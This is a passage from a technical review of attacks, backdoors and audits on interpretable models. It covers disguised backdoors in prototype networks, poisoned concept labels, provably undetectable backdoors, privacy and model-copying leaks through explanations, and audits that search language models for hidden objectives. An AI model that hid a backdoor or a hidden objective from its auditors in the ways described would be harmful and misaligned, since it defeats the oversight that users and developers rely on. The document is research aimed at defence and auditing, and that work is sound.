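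In one example, random dead pixels at medium severity changed the model's prediction from cockatoo to egret. The top concept's value fell only from 0.00066 to 0.00058, but the last layer scales each value relative to its usual spread, here about 0.00003, so the drop was almost three times that spread. A monitor tracking the overall size of the concept values would have missed this change.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the concept layer, because the CLIP embeddings keep much of their direction. At the harshest corruption level, the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted embeddings was 0.72 on ImageNet, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. To judge whether that is small, one would need to know the angle between the embeddings of two unrelated photographs.

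Comparing accuracy with and without the concept layer is more informative. The table compares the three bottlenecks with a linear probe, which classifies the same embeddings without using concepts, on clean pictures and at the middle severity level.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from image fragments | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
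| Label-free bottleneck | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |

The probe also beat every concept model on corrupted pictures. On ImageNet, it already had most of that lead on clean pictures. It lost 23.0 points to corruption, while the label-free and post-hoc bottlenecks each lost 22.3. On the birds, the concept layer added to the damage, with the probe losing 22.3 points and the bottlenecks between 26.9 and 40.7. This is less encouraging than Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds, where concepts had helped, but those models had learned their concepts from annotators' labels.

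### Keeping only the stable concepts

Some concepts move several times as far as others under corruption. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured each concept's average movement on training pictures, removed the least stable ones and retrained the last layer on clean pictures. With the best number of concepts kept for each model, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 9.5 points on corrupted bird pictures and by 0.7 to 1.3 points on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on birds, which lost 1.6. Random selections of the same size always did worse than the full set, so the benefit came from the choice of concepts rather than from having fewer.

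The largest gain came from keeping only a quarter of the 1,024 bird concepts in the model built from image fragments. Its accuracy on corrupted bird images rose to about 45%, still well below the linear probe's 59%. In the ImageNet version of this model, the stable concepts were mostly sharp crops of whole objects, while the unstable ones were blurry slivers. About half of the advantage over choosing concepts at random came from the resolution of the crops.

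The method needs corrupted examples to choose the concepts, but it seems to work on other types of corruption too, since leaving one type out of the selection gave comparable results. It was not tested against an attacker, who could look for the remaining concept that is easiest to manipulate.

### Adversarial training for concepts

Sinha and colleagues defend concept models with adversarial training aimed at the concepts. They alter each training picture to make the model's concept predictions, rather than its final answer, as wrong as possible. Their best version first trains the concept predictor alone and later the whole model.

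This reduced the success rate of erasure attacks to 18% on the digits, 23% on the birds and 1% on the knees. The attacks succeeded between 51% and 59% of the time against models trained in the same two stages without the defence. But on images that had not been attacked, the share of misclassified birds rose from 21% to 28%, and the share of wrong concepts from 11% to 18%.

Randomised smoothing can also defend against attacks. Under the gradient attacks of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of both the ordinary network and the bottleneck by 4 to 14.5 points. When the noise consisted of random concept flips, smoothing also reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures, from 100% to 88.5% for the ordinary network and 82.5% for the bottleneck.

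### Surviving a few wrong concepts

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) accept that an attacker will make the model mispredict some concepts, and they try to keep its final answer correct. Their method resembles an error-correcting code, which can restore a message after a few letters have changed because valid messages differ from each other in many letters.

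A neural probabilistic circuit is a kind of concept model. One network estimates the probability of each attribute, such as a traffic sign's colour or shape, and a second part stores how likely each class is for each combination of attributes. The robust version groups the combinations around the classes. If any two classes differ in at least d attributes, each class's group includes every combination that differs from it in up to r attributes, where

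r = (d − 1) / 2, rounded down

Suppose there are three attributes, and the only classes are (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), so d is 3 and r is 1. For a picture of the first class, an attacker has made the network assign a 90% probability to the first attribute being 2, but it still assigns a 95% probability to each of the others being 0. The most likely combination is now (2, 0, 0), at 81%. The training data contained no such combination, so the original model has little basis for assigning it a class. The robust version counts it towards (0, 0, 0) because the two differ in only one attribute. In total, the first class receives 91% of the probability and the second 9%.

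Chen and Zhao tested the original circuit and the robust version on pictures of several handwritten digits, where the task is to add the digits. With five digits and an attack on one of them, the original circuit's accuracy fell below 40% at an attack limit of 0.11, while the robust version's stayed above 80%. The robust version's lead was largest when at most r digits were attacked, and tended to shrink when more were. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was above 99%.

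These datasets suit the method unusually well because Chen and Zhao selected the combinations to make the classes very different from each other. In the five-digit set, any two classes differ in all five digits, so a single digit is enough to determine the sum. Real classes are rarely so distinct. If two bird species differ in only one or two concepts, r is zero and the method can't correct any mistakes.

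Attacking one concept can also disturb others. This happened often on traffic signs, apparently because the network had learned to infer a white background from a diamond shape. As the attack grew stronger, the network's advantage over other concept models shrank. Adversarial training prevented this by weakening the links between concepts. On synthetic faces, however, the adversarially trained version did no better than the original.

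The attacks targeted the attributes, not the final class. An attacker who knew the design would instead look for the smallest set of changes that moves a picture from one group to another. Chen and Zhao compared their model only with other concept models, so their results don't show whether it is more robust than an ordinary network. They prove that the original circuit's class probabilities can't change more than its attribute probabilities do. The second part therefore adds no weakness of its own, but the model's robustness still depends on the network that recognises the attributes.

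### An impossible distance

Simple arithmetic can sometimes reveal a mistake in a defence's reported results. SPECTRA, a defence from May 2026, uses 312 concept values between 0 and 1, and one of its reported results is that altering the model's answer takes a change of at least 4,249. The greatest possible distance between two lists of such values is √312, or about 17.7, when one is all zeros and the other all ones. If the model gives different answers for different lists, an attacker can get from any list to one with another answer by moving at most 17.7. The reported minimum is 240 times as large, so it can't be right for a model that still predicts several classes.

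The accuracy cost quoted for SPECTRA also comes from a different setting. It therefore says little about what the claimed robustness would cost.

### What a fair comparison needs

No published comparison yet isolates the effect of making predictions through concepts. An experiment that did so would give the concept model and the ordinary network the same backbone, including a layer of the same width, as Rasheed and colleagues and Hoedt and colleagues did. It would also repeat the test with several backbones, because which model performs better can change between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161.

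The models being compared should be trained on the same data, including concept labels. A useful control would be a network that predicts the concepts as a side task but computes its answer from all its features. If it resisted attack as well as the bottleneck model did, the resistance would be due to the labels rather than the bottleneck. Shuffling the concept labels would test whether their meaning matters.

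The models being compared should also have the same clean accuracy, because developers can give up some of it to gain robustness. In the ImageNet experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, for example, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7 points. If a bottleneck loses 7 points, it should be compared with an ordinary network that has lost the same 7 points through adversarial training. Where clean accuracy can't be matched exactly, researchers can train each design at several strengths of defence and compare the curves of robustness against clean accuracy.

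Finally, the attacks have to fit the model. Against a bottleneck, the attacker should try to change the final answer by optimizing through the whole network, using several loss functions and starting points, and steps small enough to explore the permitted range. If the model rounds its concepts, the attack should work on the unrounded values. If the model can still answer correctly with a few wrong concepts, the attack should look for the smallest set of wrong concepts that changes the answer. Attacks that don't use gradients, and adversarial examples made on other networks, would help reveal gradient masking. A separate attack should try to change the concepts while keeping the answer. Ordinary networks have no built-in concepts to attack this way, so researchers should report this result alongside the comparison, as a risk of the built-in explanation.

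## Tampering with training and leaks through explanations

The attacks described so far target a finished model. Someone who can influence training can plant a backdoor instead. A built-in explanation ought to help against this, because a trigger that changes the answer should appear among the reasons given for that answer.

### Disguised backdoors in a prototype network

Baniecki and Biecek tested this on PIP-Net, the prototype network that adds up positive evidence for each class. They trained PIP-Nets to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and abnormal from normal bone X-rays, then planted backdoors in the networks. The triggers were four small patches, any of which could appear in any corner of the picture.

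Explanations can reveal a careless backdoor, because a prototype may learn to respond to the trigger patch, and the explanation then highlights the corner containing it. Baniecki and Biecek therefore trained the networks to hide the backdoor. In the disguised version, the explanation of a picture with a trigger had to stay close to the explanation of the same picture without one. In the "red herring" version, the explanation could change and show new evidence for the false answer. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures before and after the attack, and the share of pictures with a trigger whose prediction changed.

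| Task and encoder | Disguised: accuracy | Disguised: changed | Red herring: accuracy | Red herring: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3 → 84.3% | 88% | 86.3 → 85.8% | 89% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3 → 82.5% | 82% | 87.0 → 85.8% | 91% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt | 87.6 → 87.5% | 91% | 87.6 → 87.6% | 97% |
| Bones, ResNet-18 | 81.2 → 76.7% | 77% | 81.2 → 74.8% | 78% |
| Bones, ResNet-50 | 82.2 → 76.9% | 75% | 82.2 → 79.5% | 85% |
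| Bones, ConvNeXt | 82.6 → 80.2% | 84% | 82.6 → 82.2% | 96% |

On average, the triggers changed about 85% of predictions. Clean accuracy fell by about five points or less in all but one case. ConvNeXt, the newest and most accurate encoder, was also the easiest to attack.

The attack can't be disguised perfectly, because PIP-Net computes its answer from the prototype scores, and changing the answer requires changing at least one score. But a small change can be enough. Suppose the evidence adds up to 4.0 for malignant and 3.5 for benign. One new match that adds 0.6 to benign reverses the diagnosis, and the doctor sees one more plausible patch of skin in the explanation. In one of Baniecki and Biecek's examples, a single new prototype accounted for the change. The explanation is still faithful in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show why the prototype responded.

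Comparing the explanations with and without the trigger would reveal the new match, but a doctor sees only one picture. Inspecting all the prototypes doesn't help either, because the pictures that illustrate them contain no triggers. The disguise sometimes failed and the network highlighted the patch, usually for one particular trigger or corner.

An attacker can hide a backdoor this way only by controlling both the training procedure and the data, and someone must later put the patch into a picture. A company that sells a finished diagnostic model could control both the procedure and the data, but someone who contributes a few training images could not.

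### Backdoors in concept labels

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models with labelled concepts to be harder to tamper with. People can compare a label such as "hooked beak" with the picture, and any shortcut the model takes will also have a label. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already studied backdoors in these models, in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, when Baniecki and Biecek wrote that nobody had.

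In the CAT attack, the trigger is a combination of concept values. The attacker overwrites some of the concept annotations in a small share of the training records and changes the class of those records to a chosen target, but leaves the pictures unchanged. On the bird photographs, the trigger involved 20 of 116 concepts. CAT uses concepts that matter little for the target class, while a stronger version, CAT+, selects values that are statistically associated with that class.

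With 5% of the bird records altered, the trigger produced the target class 36% of the time for CAT and 88% for CAT+. With 10% altered, these rates rose to 59% and 93%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.7% to about 75%. On a collection of animal photographs, both versions succeeded about 65% of the time with 10% altered.

Labelled concepts did little to expose the trigger. Lai and colleagues asked three computer vision experts to pick out the altered examples among 30 altered and 30 clean ones, judging by their concepts. They scored the experts by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that were altered with the share of altered examples that were flagged. The experts scored 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061, and three runs of GPT-4 Vision scored between 0.605 and 0.652. Flagging all 60 examples would have scored 0.667, so even the best expert barely beat that baseline. Labelling the concepts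 is of limited use when there are 116 of them, too many for a person to check.

But the success rates probably overstate the danger, because Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the concept values in their tests. A real attacker can change only the picture, and would have to make the concept predictor output all 20 of those values. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it as an open problem. Sinha and colleagues' attacks show that small changes to a picture can move concept values, but an attacker with that much control could often change the answer without a backdoor.

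Even a clean model might predict the target class once 20 concepts have been set to values that favour it. Isolating the backdoor's effect would require setting the same values in a clean model and subtracting its success rate. The results also varied greatly with the target species. The main figures are for one of the most vulnerable, and the trigger had very little effect for some others.

An auditor is more likely to detect the tampering in the training records than in the finished model's explanations. In these tests every altered record also had the wrong class, so an auditor who compared 100 random records with their pictures would expect to find about five birds labelled as the same wrong species. An auditor of a PIP-Net could also look for wrong labels, but only if the supplier handed over the data it really used. The CAT attacker needs less power over training than the PIP-Net attacker,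 since a dishonest annotator would be enough. However, the CAT attacker needs much more control over the model's inputs later.

### Splitting the concepts into groups

Some of the same researchers proposed a defence called ConceptGuard in *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It groups concepts whose names have similar meanings, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier therefore receives only part of the trigger. They tested it with 5% of the training records altered, again writing the trigger directly into the concept values.

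| Dataset and attack | Success without defence | Success with ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, CAT | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds, CAT+ | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| Animals, CAT | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals, CAT+ | 63.8% | 9.2% |

Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same or rose slightly compared with the attacked models.

ConceptGuard also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover these attacks. Each trigger concept belongs to one group, so it can corrupt at most one classifier. In the worst case that classifier moves its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two votes. The answer is therefore safe if

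number of trigger concepts ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

with a small adjustment for ties. The table's results come from four groups for the birds and six for the animals. Even a unanimous vote then protects against at most two or three trigger concepts, while the tested triggers had 20 and 17.

The measured protection also depends on the number of groups. With four groups on the animal photographs, CAT succeeded 48.8% of the time, about as often as with no defence. With five groups, CAT+ succeeded 67.5% of the time, more often than with no defence. Ten groups kept all four success rates below 20%, but required training ten classifiers. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't pick the number of groups that works best against it.

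### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Inspection provably fails to detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays a dishonest supplier to train a classifier. With a secret key, the supplier can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. They construct two kinds of backdoor, which differ in what the client can inspect.

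The first works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes the answer if it is. A client who can only send queries cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the check is explicit in the weights, and someone who inspects them can easily discover it. A strongly constrained architecture would help here. For instance, an additive model cannot perform a signature check, because the check depends on many inputs jointly.

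The second kind stays hidden even from a client who has all the weights and the training data. The main example is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. A dishonest supplier chooses weights that look random but have a hidden relationship to a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, and since

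cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

every hidden value changes sign, and so does the decision. Distinguishing these weights from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems, and modern encryption relies on that belief.

This result also applies to explanations. If an efficient explanation method gave different results for honest and backdoored versions of the network, it would be a detector, and the proof rules out efficient detectors. An explanation might look odd on an input that contains the secret pattern, but the auditor has no such input.

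The supplier needs to control only the random numbers used in training. Even a proof that the training ran exactly as agreed, on the client's own data, would not protect the client unless it also covered those numbers. A client who supplies the random numbers and verifies the computation would be protected, though the verification takes a lot of computation. The construction also has a weakness, because anyone who obtains both the original and changed versions of an input can subtract one from the other to recover the secret pattern.

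### Whether a constrained architecture escapes

The proof does not cover most of the networks in this report's earlier examples, because their weights do not stay random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and pre-trained networks have no such distribution to compare against. The lack of a proof for these networks does not show that they are safe.

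A network can be constrained and still contain a backdoor that is almost impossible to detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and developers sometimes impose similar limits to make networks robust. A supplier can plant a backdoor in these networks by changing only how it generates the first layer's random weights. The honest and backdoored networks then have nearly the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing.

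Unlike the backdoor in the 2022 paper, this one lets the supplier turn any input into a distant one that produces almost the same output. Nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot so that the network placed it much closer to the original than to another boot. The proof uses the limits on the later layers to ensure that such pairs can arise only in the first layer.

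A constraint is more useful when it simplifies everything the model computes. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender can win efficiently if the functions are easy to learn from examples or are decision trees of moderate size. Under a strong cryptographic assumption, the defender can't win efficiently if they are general circuits of moderate size.

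By this standard, a short list of rules such as CORELS produces counts as safe, and people can read the whole list. A concept bottleneck constrains only the small part of the model after the concepts, while the image network before them can still compute almost anything. Sparsity alone doesn't help much either. The gates in a digital circuit typically have only two inputs each, so a large enough network with few connections per neuron can still implement a complicated circuit.

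Limits on the attacker may matter more than limits on the architecture. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the labels of training data can't create this kind of asymmetry between attacker and defender. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training.

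Kaneko tested this on four language models, using a trigger that depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

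However, the defender must first have examples of the trigger. An existing search method could find enough of them when the trigger was a few words that had to occur together, but most runs failed when it was ten words. Built-in explanations may not reveal the trigger either, because an attacker can train them not to point to it, as the disguised backdoors in PIP-Net show.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple rule, even if the model itself is complicated. If the correct answer f is linear, with no constant term, then for any random u

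f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

To get an answer for an input x that may contain a trigger, the user queries the model on x + u and on u, then subtracts the second answer from the first. With a suitable choice of u, each query looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right. Repeating this with other values of u and combining the results reduces the remaining error. The method also works for polynomials and, in another form, for shallow decision trees. It requires no access to the weights. However, it relies on the correct answers following a mathematical rule of this kind, and recognising a bird or a tumour in a photograph is not known to follow one.

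### What explanations reveal about training data

Explanations can also help an attacker who cannot influence training and can only query the model. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies membership inference, in which the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on cancer patients, a positive answer would reveal a person's diagnosis.

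Shokri and colleagues' attack used gradient explanations. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the gradient values vary less from feature to feature for these records than for new ones. The attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training data if the variation falls below a threshold. Explanations that average over many altered copies of the input leaked less. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the copies being unrealistic, which can also make the explanations less faithful.

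A third kind of explanation lists the training records that most influenced a prediction. These lists often included the queried record itself. When the records had many features, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire training set by choosing queries carefully. People from minorities were at greater risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

All of these explanations are post-hoc. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and its list of explanation types includes neither concept layers nor prototypes. The nearest case is a simple model that a company releases as a stand-in for a black box, which can expose who was in the training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also counts interpretable models, including such stand-ins, among the targets of membership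 attacks. For the image designs described earlier, one has to infer the risks mostly from how the designs work.

ProtoPNet's explanations reveal training data without any attack, because the prototypes they display are patches of training photographs. This is harmless for photographs of birds, but with medical images it could expose part of a patient's scan. The leak is limited because the network has a fixed set of prototypes, which a hospital can review before release. PIP-Net doesn't need to show private pictures, because its prototypes are neurons that a developer can illustrate with public pictures. Heat maps may also carry some risk. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites research in which attackers reconstructed private inputs, such as faces, from explanations, and maps based on a network's activations leaked more than gradients.

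### Copying a model through its explanations

Explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model that a company offers only as a paid service. For a linear model, score = w · x, the gradient with respect to x is w itself, so one gradient explanation reveals every weight, far more than a class label does. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues copied a network for handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when each returned only a label.

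Such a comparison is informative only if the attacks differ only in the explanation, and Oksuz and colleagues note that many studies also change the attack method. In one cleaner comparison, adding explanations to the predictions raised the copy's accuracy by at most 1.5 points on two simple image datasets and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones. Withholding explanations doesn't fully prevent this kind of attack, because attackers can sometimes construct their own from the predictions.

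These studies also used post-hoc explanations, but concept bottleneck models may carry a similar risk. If the last part of the bird model is a single layer, it has 112 weights and one constant for each species. If a service returns exact concept values and species scores, each query gives an attacker one linear equation per species, so 113 sufficiently different photographs are enough to work out the whole layer. The image network is much harder to copy, though 112 concept values per photograph reveal more than one label would. Rounding the values would slow the attacker down but also make the explanation less exact. B-cos networks may be exposed in a similar way, since each explanation contains the matrix W(x) that produced the score, or enough information to work out much of it.

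This risk applies only to models that their owners keep private. OpenAI and Guide Labs have released the weights of their readable language models, so anyone can copy them without an attack.

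## What an auditor gains from a built-in explanation

An outsider can audit a model to the extent that they can reproduce a decision, find what caused it, predict what the model will do with new inputs, detect unreported faults, and check that a repair has worked. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) says that Guide Labs, the company he co-founded, designs its models from the start to be auditable. A built-in explanation supports such a claim better for some of these tasks than for others.

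### What each design helps with

To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs the weights, the input, the code and any random numbers the program drew. Good records make this possible even for an ordinary network, and a readable design can't replace them. Ordinary and readable networks differ more on the other four tasks.

| Design | Cause of a decision | Behaviour on new inputs | Unreported faults | Checking a repair |
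|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list or additive model | Complete | Exact | Any that show in the rules or curves | Exact |
| Concept bottleneck | From concepts to answer | Exact once the concept values are known | Odd weights on concepts | Exact for those weights |
| Prototype network | Which matches counted, but not why | Little help | Odd prototypes | Partial, by removing a prototype |
| B-cos network | Each pixel's contribution | Little help | Patterns that recur across many maps | Little help |
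| Weight-sparse transformer | The circuit, if the search finds the real one | Some help on simple tasks | Little help without examples of the fault | Partial, by cutting connections |
| Steerling-8B | Each concept's share of a token's score | Little help | Odd concepts | Partial, by suppressing a concept |

The difference is clearest when a developer repairs the model. The last of the three CORELS rules predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. If the developer deletes it, predictions can change only for people with more than three prior offences whom the earlier rules don't cover. An auditor can confirm this by reading the two remaining rules. In a concept bottleneck, a corrected weight between "hooked beak" and a species is just as easy to check. But if the beak detector was responding to the background, the developer has to repair an opaque image network, and the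 auditor has to test it like any other.

### Swapping the concept detectors

The argument that built-in explanations make a model auditable has four premises: that the explanation is faithful, that people read it correctly, that it covers all the behaviour that matters, and that reading it reveals faults that testing would miss.

The first premise is only partly true of the designs described so far. Leakage can make a concept value carry information beyond the concept it is named for, and researchers disagree about whether the circuits they extract from sparse transformers are the ones the full model uses.

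*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) describes a method that an auditor can use to look for private meanings. The auditor trains two models separately on the same list of concepts, then connects one model's concept detectors to the other's final classifier. If "hooked beak" means the same thing in both, the combined model should work about as well as the originals. The leaky model described earlier told two species apart by whether the wing-bar score was slightly higher than the beak score. Nothing in another model's training would lead its detectors to reproduce that pattern, so the combined model would confuse the two species.

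Swapping reduced accuracy on the bird photographs by less than one percentage point when the models were fully trained on the concept labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also gradually reduced the weight of the concept loss on an artificial task. The models stayed almost perfectly accurate on their own, but accuracy after a swap fell to chance. The check is easy for anyone who can train a second model, but it can't catch a shortcut that both models share. If both recognise a crow first and infer its black wings from that, their detectors will agree and the swap will succeed.

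### Readers who can't tell right from wrong

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use visual explanations to judge a classifier's answers. It compared four methods in 19 online studies with 50 people each. ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet have built-in explanations, while GradCAM produces post-hoc heat maps. ProtoTree checks for one prototype after another, like a decision tree, and BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the picture.

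In one task, people saw a bird photograph with a single prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions with their explanations and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers photographs the model classified correctly.

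| Method | Believed a right prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the right one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

The first two columns show that a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a ProtoPNet is right 80% of the time. It gives a right answer and convinces the reader in 0.80 × 0.732 = 58.6% of cases, and gives a wrong answer but still convinces the reader in 0.20 × 0.536 = 10.7%. When the explanation convinces the reader, the chance that the answer is right is therefore 58.6 / (58.6 + 10.7), or about 85%, only slightly above the original 80%.

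People still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. The larger figure was for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

*HIVE* may underrate prototype networks. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes it for hiding the similarity scores, sorting the prototypes by class, and asking for finer ratings than people can give reliably. But Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in a pilot study found the full ProtoTree overwhelming.

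### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Even a very simple explanation can distract people from a mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the formula, which had either two or eight features.

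People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw all eight weights were the worst. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did, although following them would have improved their estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The price was too high because the model's formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In the third, everyone wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth showed the model first again, and the people who saw the formula did worse unless a message pointed out the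 unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. If so, an auditor who reviews individual decisions should form a view of each case before reading the explanation.

### Correcting concepts by hand

Newer studies of concept bottleneck models are more encouraging. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 people on two tasks, identifying fraudulent emails and telling two species of sparrow apart. Each model used only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. Each participant classified ten items, and the model got eight of them right.

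| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts never significantly improved their overall accuracy compared with showing only the answer. But on emails the model had misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is the most promising result in these studies for an auditor, because the explanation helped people reject a wrong answer. Bogani and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind with birds.

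People also changed concepts that the model had misjudged more often than those it had judged correctly (33% against 5% on the birds). Still, two thirds of the mistakes remained, even though the screen showed only six concepts and Bogani and colleagues had picked photographs in which all six were visible. About a third of the people never changed anything. Excluding them, accuracy on the birds was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone, though people who choose to interact may be more motivated.

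*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Seven of them made 93 changes to the model's concepts, and only 14 of these altered its answer. Clinicians who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others. In a second study, with 104 people playing blackjack, changing concepts made players agree with the model more often but did not make them significantly more accurate.

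The clinicians' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Koh and colleagues got much better results with a simulated expert who never made a mistake. Twelve clinicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Most of these readers judged one case at a time and had a few minutes to learn how the model worked. An auditor examines the whole model, can run experiments on it, and may have weeks. The studies are therefore a better guide to how a doctor would use an explanation than to how an auditor would.

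### Finding faults that testing would miss

While designing their experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their apartment-price formula and saw that it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Two extra bathrooms would therefore add $700,000 to the predicted price of a one-bedroom apartment. Their sales data contained no apartment for which the two-feature and eight-feature formulas made the same bad prediction, so they invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Tests on the real sales could not have included it. They add that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a black box.

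Gao and colleagues similarly read the bracket circuit in their language model and worked out how to make the model miscount. In both cases, reading the model revealed a fault and the input that would trigger it. But the first model was a short formula, and Gao and colleagues read only one circuit, chosen because it looked simple.

The price formula also covers every possible apartment, while an explanation of a single input can't reveal a trigger missing from that input, such as the sticker in the backdoor described earlier. If a fault affects one input in a million, ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of including an affected input, and reading the explanations doesn't raise that chance. Per-input explanations help most when the auditor already has a suspicious case and wants to know its cause.

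Explanations of the weights can cover more, but they also have limits. A list of concepts includes only properties that someone thought of in advance or managed to name afterwards. Some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient inspection of the weights. If a developer has trained the model to score well on explanation measures, good scores are weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

### Blind audits of ordinary language models

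Researchers can measure auditing directly with a game in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another has to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic replaced the human players with AI agents. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Winning required both interpretability tools and a search through the training data.

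Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that those interpretability tools had worked by leading the auditor back to the training data that planted the objective. In a real model, such data might be very rare or absent. Anthropic therefore tried the game without access to the data, using a new post-hoc tool. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of internal activations in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. Auditors with this tool won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those with only other tools. The descriptions are sometimes false, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

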